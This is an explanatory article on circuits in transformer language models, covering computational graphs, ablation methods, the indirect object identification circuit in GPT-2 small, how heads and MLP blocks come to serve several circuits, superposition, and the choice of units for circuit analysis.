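# Circuits in Transformers: Defining and Isolating Them When Components Are Shared

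## What a circuit in a transformer is

A circuit is the part of a neural network's computation that researchers consider responsible for one of its behaviours. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network by working out the algorithm inside it. In language models, the network is nearly always a transformer, and researchers mostly study small, well-defined behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name or continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. A circuit for such a behaviour consists of some of the transformer's parts and the connections between them.

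Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is out of date, but Chen, Jin and colleagues note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) that GPT-2 is the only model that all the earlier methods for finding circuits support.

### Tokens, heads and MLP blocks

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In many models " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, while the same name at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a final matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.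 The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

Each layer works in two stages. In the first, several attention heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) move information between token positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the work of a head separates into two independent operations. One determines where the head looks, the other what it copies from there. The output of a head at position $i$ is

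$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x).$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and it depends only on the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head writes into the residual stream. In a one-layer model, what a head copies from "keep" therefore does not depend on whether the present word is "in" or "at", so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

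The second stage is the MLP block, a small feed-forward network. It passes the vector at one position through a hidden layer of neurons and adds the result back to that vector. It has no access to other positions, so only heads can move information between them. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, for a total of 156 components.

### From a sum to a graph

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, one line describes a whole layer. Let $x_i$ be the state that enters layer $i$, $H_i$ the set of its heads and $m_i$ its MLP block. Then

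$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i) + m_i(x_i^{\text{mid}}), \qquad x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i).$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives the final state as the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and all MLP blocks:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_i \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i) + \sum_i m_i(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Both equations leave out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, which the literature usually sets aside for clarity.

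In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) consider a small model with one layer, two heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an MLP block $f_1$. Its output is $x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0) + f_1(x_0 + h_1(x_0) + h_2(x_0))$. The two heads read only the embedding $x_0$. The MLP block reads the sum of the embedding and both heads' outputs, so in the model's computational graph it receives an edge from each of the three. The output is a sum of four terms, so it receives four edges. In general, when a component computes a function of a sum $a + b$, the graph has an edge to it from $a$ and another from $b$. In a full transformer, this rule connects every component to all components in later layers, and each head also to the MLP block in its own layer.

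In GPT-2 small the final sum has 157 terms (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the embedding), so there are 157 edges into the output. Each head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, and researchers usually count these as three edges. There are 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, with 144 pairs of heads per layer pair and three edges per head pair, which makes 28,512 edges between heads. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts the remaining edges as 3,744 between a head and an MLP block or the embedding, 78 among the MLP blocks and the embedding, and the 157 into the output. The total is 32,491.

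Other conventions give very different totals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) puts the number of possible edges at 10,296, which is the total if only edges from a component into a later head are counted, once each. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each node, which increases the graph of GPT-2 small to roughly 590,000 edges on an average name-completion prompt. The claim that a circuit contains two per cent of the edges is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the full graph is defined.

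Most edges join layers that are not neighbours. The program that runs the model contains no such connections, since each layer adds to the running vector and passes the result to the next layer. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify the long edges by the additivity of the residual stream. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), edges that skip at least one layer make up 62% of the edges in circuits from Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and 89% in the larger Pythia-410m. Large shares are to be expected, though, because 55 of the 66 pairs of layers in a twelve-layer model are not neighbours, so even a random selection of edges would mostly skip layers.

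In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), 1,051 of the 28,512 possible edges between heads in GPT-2, fewer than 4%, pass a statistical test for a real link. The median distance between writer and reader is five layers for these edges, compared with four for all eligible pairs. The low share of links is unsurprising because each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream's dimensions, so two heads can easily not interact.

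### Taking parts away

The graph shows which parts of the model could influence which others. To find out which parts matter for a given behaviour, researchers disable some of them and measure how the output changes. They call this ablation, or knocking out, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over a set of reference prompts. Interchange ablation replaces it with the part's output on another prompt. This is usually a contrast prompt, which differs minimally from the original but changes how the behaviour comes out.

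Researchers can ablate a whole component or a single edge. When they ablate an edge, only the component at its far end receives the substitute, and the other components that read the output still get the original. An edge-level circuit can thus include a head's contribution to one later component and exclude its contribution to another. Yu and colleagues observe that "cutting" an edge has become ambiguous. Zero ablation removes a term from the sum, while the other two forms replace it with a substitute that may share information with the original.

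### Five definitions

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described "circuit" in 2022 as "a fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". The main definitions differ in their units and edges, and in what a subgraph must do to count as a circuit.

The oldest definition comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a set of features joined by weighted edges. A feature is a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, that typically responds to a recognisable property such as a curve at a certain angle. Edges run only between adjacent layers, and their weights are those of the trained network. In one circuit, window features excite a car detector at the top of its field of view, and wheel features excite it at the bottom. Olah and colleagues read this explanation directly from the weights. To check their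 account of the curve detectors, they set all the weights by hand to match it and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

Elhage and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, though only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Their unit is the path, a route from the input tokens to the output. Multiplying out the equations of a one-layer model gives the logits as a sum with one term per path, and each path runs either directly from embedding to logits or through one head. In a two-layer model, some paths pass through two heads in succession. Elhage and colleagues also use "circuit" for each half of a head. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies. The weights alone determine every path, so the definition doesn't depend on a task or set of prompts. The difficulty is the size of the tables that describe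 these paths. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single head copies has about 2.5 billion entries.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the behaviour part of the definition of a circuit. They looked for an induced subgraph of the computational graph that is "human-understandable and responsible for completing the task". "Induced" means that one chooses only the nodes and includes every edge between them. Their nodes were attention heads at particular token positions. They ran a circuit by itself by mean-ablating every node outside it, and judged it by its faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour), completeness and minimality.

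Conmy and colleagues choose edges instead. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose interchange ablation changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. For the task of continuing "from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

The strictest definition comes from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They require the subgraph to perform the task with everything outside it set to zero, and the rest of the model to drop to chance once the subgraph is removed. They object to mean and interchange ablation because the substitute values often retain traces of the original input, so a circuit may pass its test with outside help. They called the resulting subgraph a circuit in 2024, but the 2025 version of their work calls it a "sheaf", meaning a set of edges and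 individual weights that preserves the behaviour when it runs in isolation.

The difference is large in practice. On the name-completion task, a circuit found by ACDC picked the right name 51.6% of the time when Yu and colleagues zeroed the rest of the model, which is close to chance. Their own method found a sheaf that was right every time, with about 2% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights. A set of edges can therefore be a circuit by Conmy and colleagues' definition without being a sheaf.

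Only Wang and colleagues make human-readability part of the definition. Olah and colleagues instead claim that circuits will turn out to be readable, a strong claim since their nodes are supposed to be meaningful features from the start. Elhage and colleagues obtain terms that are readable in principle but too large to hold in mind. Conmy and colleagues leave hypotheses about what the nodes do to a separate step after the search has found a circuit. A sheaf likewise qualifies by its performance alone. A report that a team has "found the circuit" for a behaviour may therefore refer to an algorithm in plain words or to a list of edges that nobody has interpreted. Today "circuit" usually means a subgraph of the computational graph responsible for one behaviour, which is the core that the last three definitions share.

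### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues isolated in GPT-2 small for a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be followed by "Mary". They generated these prompts by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

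One simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, strike out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit for this task with 26 heads in seven classes. The table gives their roles for the example sentence. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both layers and heads counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act and look | What they do |
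|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", looking at the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the next position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", looking at the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", looking at "went" | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
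| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", looking at the second "John" | Change the queries of the name movers so that they avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", looking at "Mary" | Copy the name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", looking at "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At the final "to", with varying patterns | Take over when the name movers are missing |

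The evidence for these roles is uneven and is strongest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues applied the copying matrices of these heads to the internal state at a name, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token heads, they relied largely on attention patterns and say they left out further checks for lack of time. They can only guess why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. These heads may hedge the prediction and so limit the loss from a confident mistake.

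The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered prompts, in which one signal or both were reversed or random. The resulting logit difference is approximately

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

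Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying.

The table contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads, the only components that move information between positions. In their main experiments, they left every MLP block running, along with the embeddings and layer normalisation. In a side experiment, removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm. Removing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing all the others together brought it down to −1.1, so that the model preferred "John". The 26 heads therefore rely on the MLP blocks to complete the sentence correctly, but the published circuit doesn't include what those blocks contribute.

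### One behaviour at a time

From Wang and colleagues onwards, each definition starts from a single behaviour, specified by a set of prompts, and ends with a single subgraph. All of them allow the same head to appear in the subgraph for another behaviour, and the IOI work contains early signs that this happens. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, where there are no indirect objects to identify. The previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three strongest at finding duplicates. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affected the logit of the next token in these sequences.

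The connections between heads do not follow task boundaries either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* divides the heads of GPT-2 into five groups by how densely they are linked. One group of 30 heads contains all five heads that the study classes as induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers. Head 4.11, from the first row of the table, is the top-ranked writer into the keys of each of those induction heads.

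Head 4.11 can thus belong to both the circuit for IOI and the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. Ablating it then damages both behaviours, and the definitions of the two circuits don't specify which part of its computation belongs to each.

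## How one component comes to serve several circuits

A transformer's components come to belong to several circuits because they all communicate through the residual stream, and the architecture reserves no part of that stream for a particular task.

### Writing and reading along directions

A component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and each row of that matrix measures how far the stream extends in one direction. Any later component can read any direction, and it reads the sum of everything earlier components have written along that direction. A vector stays in the stream until some layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons mostly remove vectors this way, which would free dimensions for later use.

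Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and a head wrote the vector (3, 2) into it. Reader A takes the first coordinate and gets 3, and reader B takes the second and gets 2. If A is used for one task and B for another, the head belongs to both circuits. A third reader, C, reads along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4.

| Intervention | Head's output | A gets | B gets | C gets |
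|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Zero the whole head | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first direction only | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

Zeroing the head breaks both A's task and B's. Removing only the first direction breaks A's task and takes away about half of C's input. It leaves B's task intact, but only because A and B read from orthogonal directions.

In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 dimensions, and each head writes into a subspace of at most 64 of them. Multiplying the input matrix of a later component by the output matrix of an earlier one shows how much of the earlier component's output the later one reads. Elhage and colleagues call this product, $W_I W_O$, the virtual weights between the two. If it is close to zero, the later component reads almost nothing from the earlier one, even though they share the stream. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head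 Weight Subspaces* (2026) compares two heads using only the angles between their subspaces. This measure shows the known interactions among the IOI heads more clearly than an older score does. It also identifies head 4.7 of GPT-2 small as a hub that acts as an "identity head", passing on what it reads largely unchanged.

Previous token heads, and the induction heads that read their output, show that many heads can share the same directions. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) shuffled the query-key matrices among a model's induction heads and, separately, the output-value matrices among its previous token heads. The probabilities of the correct predictions hardly fell. All these heads use one small subspace, so any of the induction heads can read what any of the previous token heads writes. Other circuits can therefore use a previous token head's output even when that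 head is part of a particular circuit.

### Reuse

Two circuits can share a component for different reasons. In the simplest case, called reuse here, the component performs the same operation for both tasks.

Induction heads are the standard example of a component that serves several circuits. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the predicted probability of B. This helps wherever text repeats, and in the IOI circuit the same heads help detect a repeated name. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Heads in early layers often match the token exactly. Matching is looser in middle layers, where some heads match words across languages, antonyms, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

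One of these heads matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues traced the match to the query-key side of the head, which pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value side copies what the head attends to, exactly as in a literal induction head, so the two kinds of head differ only in what counts as a match.

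Reuse is harder to establish when the only evidence is that several tasks depend on the same head. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) isolated circuits in GPT-2 small for three sequence-continuation tasks, including numerals and number words. Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 belong to all three circuits, and ablating any one of them lowers performance by more than 20% on every task. The same holds for head 0.1, which detects duplicate tokens in the IOI circuit. Since the three tasks are closely related, the natural explanation is that each head performs the same operation in all of them. But head 0.1 might equally do one thing for names in IOI and another for numbers, and ablation would give the same results.

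### Co-location

Some heads perform several unrelated operations. The first clear case came from a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes how this model predicts argument names in a function's documentation. The circuit contains a head that does different things in different parts of the prompt.

In a 2023 follow-up, researchers examined that head, 1.4, on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. It attended to the few preceding tokens in some places and acted as an induction head in others. At the start of an indented line, it often attended to an earlier line with a deeper indent. To check that these patterns mattered, the researchers wrote prompts for each behaviour and, at the relevant position, forced the head to attend only to the start of the text. The share of correct top predictions fell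 from 93% to 25% on the induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on the previous-token prompts, where the average probability of the right token still more than halved. A large share of the head's attention patterns fitted none of the simple categories, so the list of its functions is incomplete.

Luger and colleagues found a tidier case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had shown that one early head helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". It similarly joins the two tokens into which the model splits a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main axes of variation, the three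 behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots.

Even here, the description of each function is rough. The head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the analysis of its features had suggested this cutoff. Luger and colleagues think a more direct test would be to split the head into three smaller heads and show that together they reproduce its output, but no one has done this yet.

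Most attention heads seem to have several functions. An analysis of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, based on the ten most prominent features in each head's output, estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. Because the analysis covered only ten features per head, it could have missed further roles in the heads that appeared to have only one.

Whether a case counts as reuse or co-location depends on how one describes the operation. Researchers first called another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 an "answer selection" head because it finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it also active in sentiment classification and dialogue, with entirely different features involved each time, which suggests co-location. However, the head's output-value side always copies the content of the attended token, and its key matrix maps features that are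 nearly at right angles in the residual stream onto nearly the same key. Many different signs that content is relevant thus become one signal. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, very general behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

If a head performs two operations, dividing it more finely may separate the two circuits by assigning one operation to each. This does not work when the circuits reuse the same operation, because both need it.

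### Common support

A component may also supply something that nearly every input needs. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block supplies the identity of each token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested how much the later layers still depend on the original embedding once this block has added its output. The study deleted the embedding from the residual stream at that point and measured the model's average prediction loss on 3,000 documents. The loss was 3.044, slightly lower than the intact model's 3.047. Later layers evidently get the token's identity from the block's output, which the study treats as part of an "effective embedding". This explains why the preference for the right name reversed when Wang and colleagues removed the block. Removing it would hurt any task that depends on which word stands where, whether or not the block does anything specific to names.

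The same block supports the attention sink, in which many heads place much of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured this over all layers except the first three and the last, and found that on average 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to the first position.

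The mechanism has three steps. First, the MLP block turns the position vector of the first token into a vector with extremely large values in a few coordinates. Second, the key matrices of later heads read exactly these coordinates. Third, GPT-2 adds a fixed vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query in a head, which contributes the term

$$\Delta_j = b_Q^T W_K x_j$$

to the attention score of position $j$. The term does not depend on which token is doing the attending. For the first position it is very large, so nearly every later token attends there.

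Ran-Milo and colleagues then swapped signals between the first two positions. The first position kept its share of attention when they swapped the raw position vectors and left the MLP's contribution in place, but its share fell to 3.5% when they swapped the versions that the MLP block had processed. Setting the query bias to zero more than halved the sink. Other architectures have sinks without a query bias or without position vectors of this kind, so these details are particular to GPT-2.

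A similar result arises differently in larger models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, mainly their MLP blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 MLP blocks adds these values and the next to last cancels them. In between, they stay in the residual stream and dominate it, because other layers' contributions to the same coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. After normalisation, the affected tokens' states are nearly the same on every input, so they act like additional fixed parameters of the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds a single layer after which the first token's state points in an almost constant direction, with sinks in the layers that follow.

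Ablating such a block disturbs heads throughout the model, and with them many circuits at once. Showing that the block is necessary for some task is therefore weak evidence that it has anything to do with that task in particular. In principle, models can do without this kind of support. Sun and colleagues could suppress either the extreme values or the sinks by changing how they built or trained a model, without making it worse at predicting text. In a finished model, however, the other components have adapted to the extreme values and sinks.

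### Thousands of neurons behind one node

Another reason MLP blocks appear in many circuits is that each block is a very large node. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, or 3,072 in GPT-2 small. If one task needs twenty of these neurons and another task needs twenty different ones, both tasks' circuits contain the block, and ablating it removes all 3,072.

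*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows that a single node, such as an MLP block, can contain neurons with different roles. In the last MLP block of GPT-2 small, seven neurons respond to different aspects of normal language, and one "exception" neuron indicates which of two processing paths is in use. The study interprets 27 neurons, including these eight, as a legible program that determines whether the block intervenes in the prediction. About 3,040 others make context-dependent adjustments, and their function remains opaque.

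The effect on circuits is visible in larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 234 to 1,188 components each. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and the components that circuits for different tasks share are mostly MLP blocks. In two Gemma 2 models, one search method produced circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks. When single neurons are used as nodes, the same models have 300 to 1,000 times as many nodes, and only the circuits for closely related tasks still overlap.

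A head can write in up to 64 independent directions, so two unrelated functions can use different ones, and a later component can distinguish them from that head's output alone. A neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the strength varies. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron with two meanings therefore needs other neurons to show which one applies. In this arrangement, called superposition, the meaning lies in a combination of neurons, each of which also takes part in other combinations.

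### How much superposition can carry

Superposition is possible because a space of many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If we use one of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions as an axis, their dot product is the other vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this is about 0.036.

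A component that reads one such direction thus also picks up about 3.6% of a signal on another. These disturbances vary in sign and partly cancel, so $z$ unwanted signals, each as strong as the wanted one, add up to roughly $0.036\sqrt{z}$ times the wanted signal. That is 0.11 for ten unwanted signals, 0.36 for a hundred and 1 for 768. A model can therefore use many more than 768 directions, as long as only a few carry a signal at the same time.

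Storing signals in this way is much easier than computing with them. A mathematical construction from 2024 packs many small networks into a large one that has too few neurons for each to have its own. Its errors grew out of control over several layers, and its developers corrected it in 2025. The corrected version uses plain feed-forward networks, with no attention or residual stream. It packs $T$ small networks, each with $d$ neurons per layer, into a large network with $D$ neurons per layer, where $Td > D$. At most $z$ of the small networks are active on any input.

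The construction divides each layer of the large network into $d$ blocks. The first neuron of every small network goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Each small neuron gets $S$ copies within its block, and any two small networks share at most one large neuron there. The average of the copies gives the small neuron's value. The weights of the large network are

$$W^l = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t^l\, w_t^l\, U_t^{l-1}.$$

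From right to left, $U_t^{l-1}$ averages the copies in the previous layer, $w_t^l$ applies the small network's weights, and $E_t^l$ distributes the result to the copies in the next layer. The sum runs over all $T$ networks, so the inactive networks' weights are present on every input.

This is where the main error comes from. Signals from active networks leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them, with a typical size of $\sqrt{zd/D}$. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive networks process the leaked signal, and part of it returns to the active networks as noise. From the second layer on, the error in an active network, relative to a signal of size 1, is about

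$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}.$$

The construction works on average if $zTd^2/D^2$ is small. For every small network to work on every input, $z^2\log(T)\,Td^2/D^2$ must be small. A small network has $d^2$ weights per layer and the large one has $D^2$, so the small networks together must have fewer weights than the large one. Apart from the factors for $z$ and the logarithm, the large network can hold up to $D^2/d^2$ small ones, compared with $D/d$ if each had its own neurons. By contrast, the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

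The errors stay within these bounds only if few networks are active, because the neurons have to block the noise. They are ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. A large neuron that only inactive networks use receives a little noise, stays below its threshold and passes nothing on. A neuron that an active network uses passes on noise along with the signal, so if many networks are active, most neurons pass on noise. Without any blocking, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which is greater than 1 whenever the networks have to share neurons.

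The developers then tested the construction with weights they set by hand. Each small network had four neurons per layer and, when its on-switch was set to 1, rotated a two-dimensional vector five times by its own random angle. They packed 557 of these networks into layers of 1,000 neurons, with six copies of each small neuron, so a large neuron held copies from about 13 different networks on average. Without sharing, only 250 networks would have fit.

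The average network did better than a trivial guess for the first three rotations, or for four if it was the only active one. In the worst case, all 557 networks still beat the guess for two rotations when only one was active, and for one rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one network failed at the first rotation for some input. In the deeper layers, the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off. These let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons, a process the developers call a "seizure".

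According to one of the developers, the method works as long as $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004, where $T$ is the number of small networks, $d$ is their width, and $D$ is the width of the layers that hold them. For networks of width four in layers of 1,000 neurons, that allows 250 networks, exactly as many as fit without sharing neurons. Wider layers should leave more room, since the limit grows with the square of the layer width, and extra layers for correcting errors might also help. At the scale of the experiment, though, having independent circuits share neurons gained very little.

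The developers suspect that language models rely less on this kind of packing than people often assume. The facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France lead to the same answer, so one set of neurons could serve both. Such reuse would save neurons without adding noise. They offer this as speculation, and a trained model may also have found better packing methods than theirs. If they are right, many overlaps between circuits reflect shared operations that no finer choice of units will separate.

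### When a head counts as a unit

Several heads can also carry out one function together, and then it is unclear whether the head is the right unit at all. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies this in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, so the researchers know exactly what the model should compute for each factor. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already shown that transformers represent such factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, even when there is ample room for a joint representation.

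With the factors so neatly separated, one might expect a separate head for each. The study finds that this need not happen. Let $P_k$ pick out the subspace of factor $k$. What position $j$ contributes to position $i$ for this factor is

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, P_k W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j,$$

and the task fixes only this sum over heads. If a factor needs a total weight of 0.5 on the previous token, one head can attend to it with weight 0.5 and copy the signal at full strength. Two heads that attend with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and copy at half strength give the same result. In the trained models, some heads specialise in one factor, some combine to handle one, and some contribute to several factors at once. Which of these happens depends on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

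A head has a single attention pattern on a given input, so whether it can serve two hidden factors can depend on their statistics. If the relevance of past tokens falls by a factor of 0.7 per token for both factors, the same pattern suits both, and one head could serve them. If it falls by 0.7 for one and by 0.3 for the other, no single pattern suits both.

The study proposes measuring *effective subspace attention*, which combines the attention patterns of all heads with what they write into a factor's subspace. This quantity can match the theoretical prediction even when the individual heads look uninterpretable. However, measuring it requires knowing the subspaces in advance, and nobody knows them for a language model.

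A four-layer language model with 67 million parameters provides evidence from natural text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that can extend over several heads. Head 1 in layer 1 looks like an ordinary previous token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and most other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. A single piece of the query weights is responsible for this attention in all of them. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. The heads seem to read from largely different subspaces, which suggests that they divide the work of carrying information forward, though the measured differences are small.

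The same piece of the query weights has a second use. Together with another piece of the key weights, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. This happens in most heads of the layer, including head 1, at short range in some and at long range in others. Head 1 therefore has at least two functions, and it shares each with other heads in the layer.

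It is less clear how often a function is spread so thinly that no single head reveals it. Luger and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but know of no confirmed one in a large language model. The previous-token behaviour isn't an example, because it is visible in head 1 alone, although someone who looked only at that head would miss most of the components that carry it out.

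## Choosing the units of the circuit

Before isolating a circuit, we have to decide what its nodes are. Coarse nodes can make two circuits overlap when finer nodes would keep them separate, as in the case of the MLP blocks.

### Heads and MLP blocks

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks are the coarsest units in common use. GPT-2 small has only 156 of them, so a researcher can ablate each one in turn. A head also has an attention pattern, which shows where it gets its information on a given prompt. An MLP block has no comparable pattern to inspect, so including one in a circuit often means only that ablating it hurts performance. At this level, an overlap between circuits looks the same whether it comes from reuse, co-location or common support.

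### Queries, keys and values

Splitting each head's input into queries, keys and values gives GPT-2 small 432 head inputs instead of 144. This separates edges that affect where a head attends from edges that affect what it copies. Without the split, the IOI graph would show that the S-inhibition heads connect to the name movers, but not that they act on the name movers' queries.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used the split to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. On this account, when an induction head processes the last token of A B … A, its query depends only on that token, its value only on B, and its key only on what a previous token head has written. They fed the real text into the two induction heads along these routes and a different text along the others. A score of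 100% would mean the loss on every token stayed the same, and 0% would mean the loss was preserved no better than when everything that passes through the induction heads was replaced.

The value part of the account scored 64%, the query part 49% and the key part 53%, but all three together scored only 28%. Part of the gap arose because several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on the current token in a transformed form, which the induction heads also read. Adding those routes raised the value score to 86% and the query score to 73%, but the key score only to 56%. The keys apparently also carry information from further back than the previous token. A list of the heads involved would not have shown that the keys were the poorly explained part.

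### Edges and paths

Edges can separate two uses of a node that a node-level circuit treats as one. If a head's output reaches one component in the first task and a different one in the second, both circuits include the head but share none of its outgoing edges.

Two tasks can also share an edge. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small writes into the keys of induction head 5.5 both in IOI and in repeated random sequences. In IOI, the induction head then passes its signal to the S-inhibition heads, while in a repeated sequence an induction head can directly raise the logit of the next token. To distinguish these two uses of 4.11, one has to specify the whole path from input to output.

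Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this by copying every shared node once for each route that passes through it. Take a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$, in which the input $x$ appears four times and $f_0$ twice. Giving each appearance of $x$ its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

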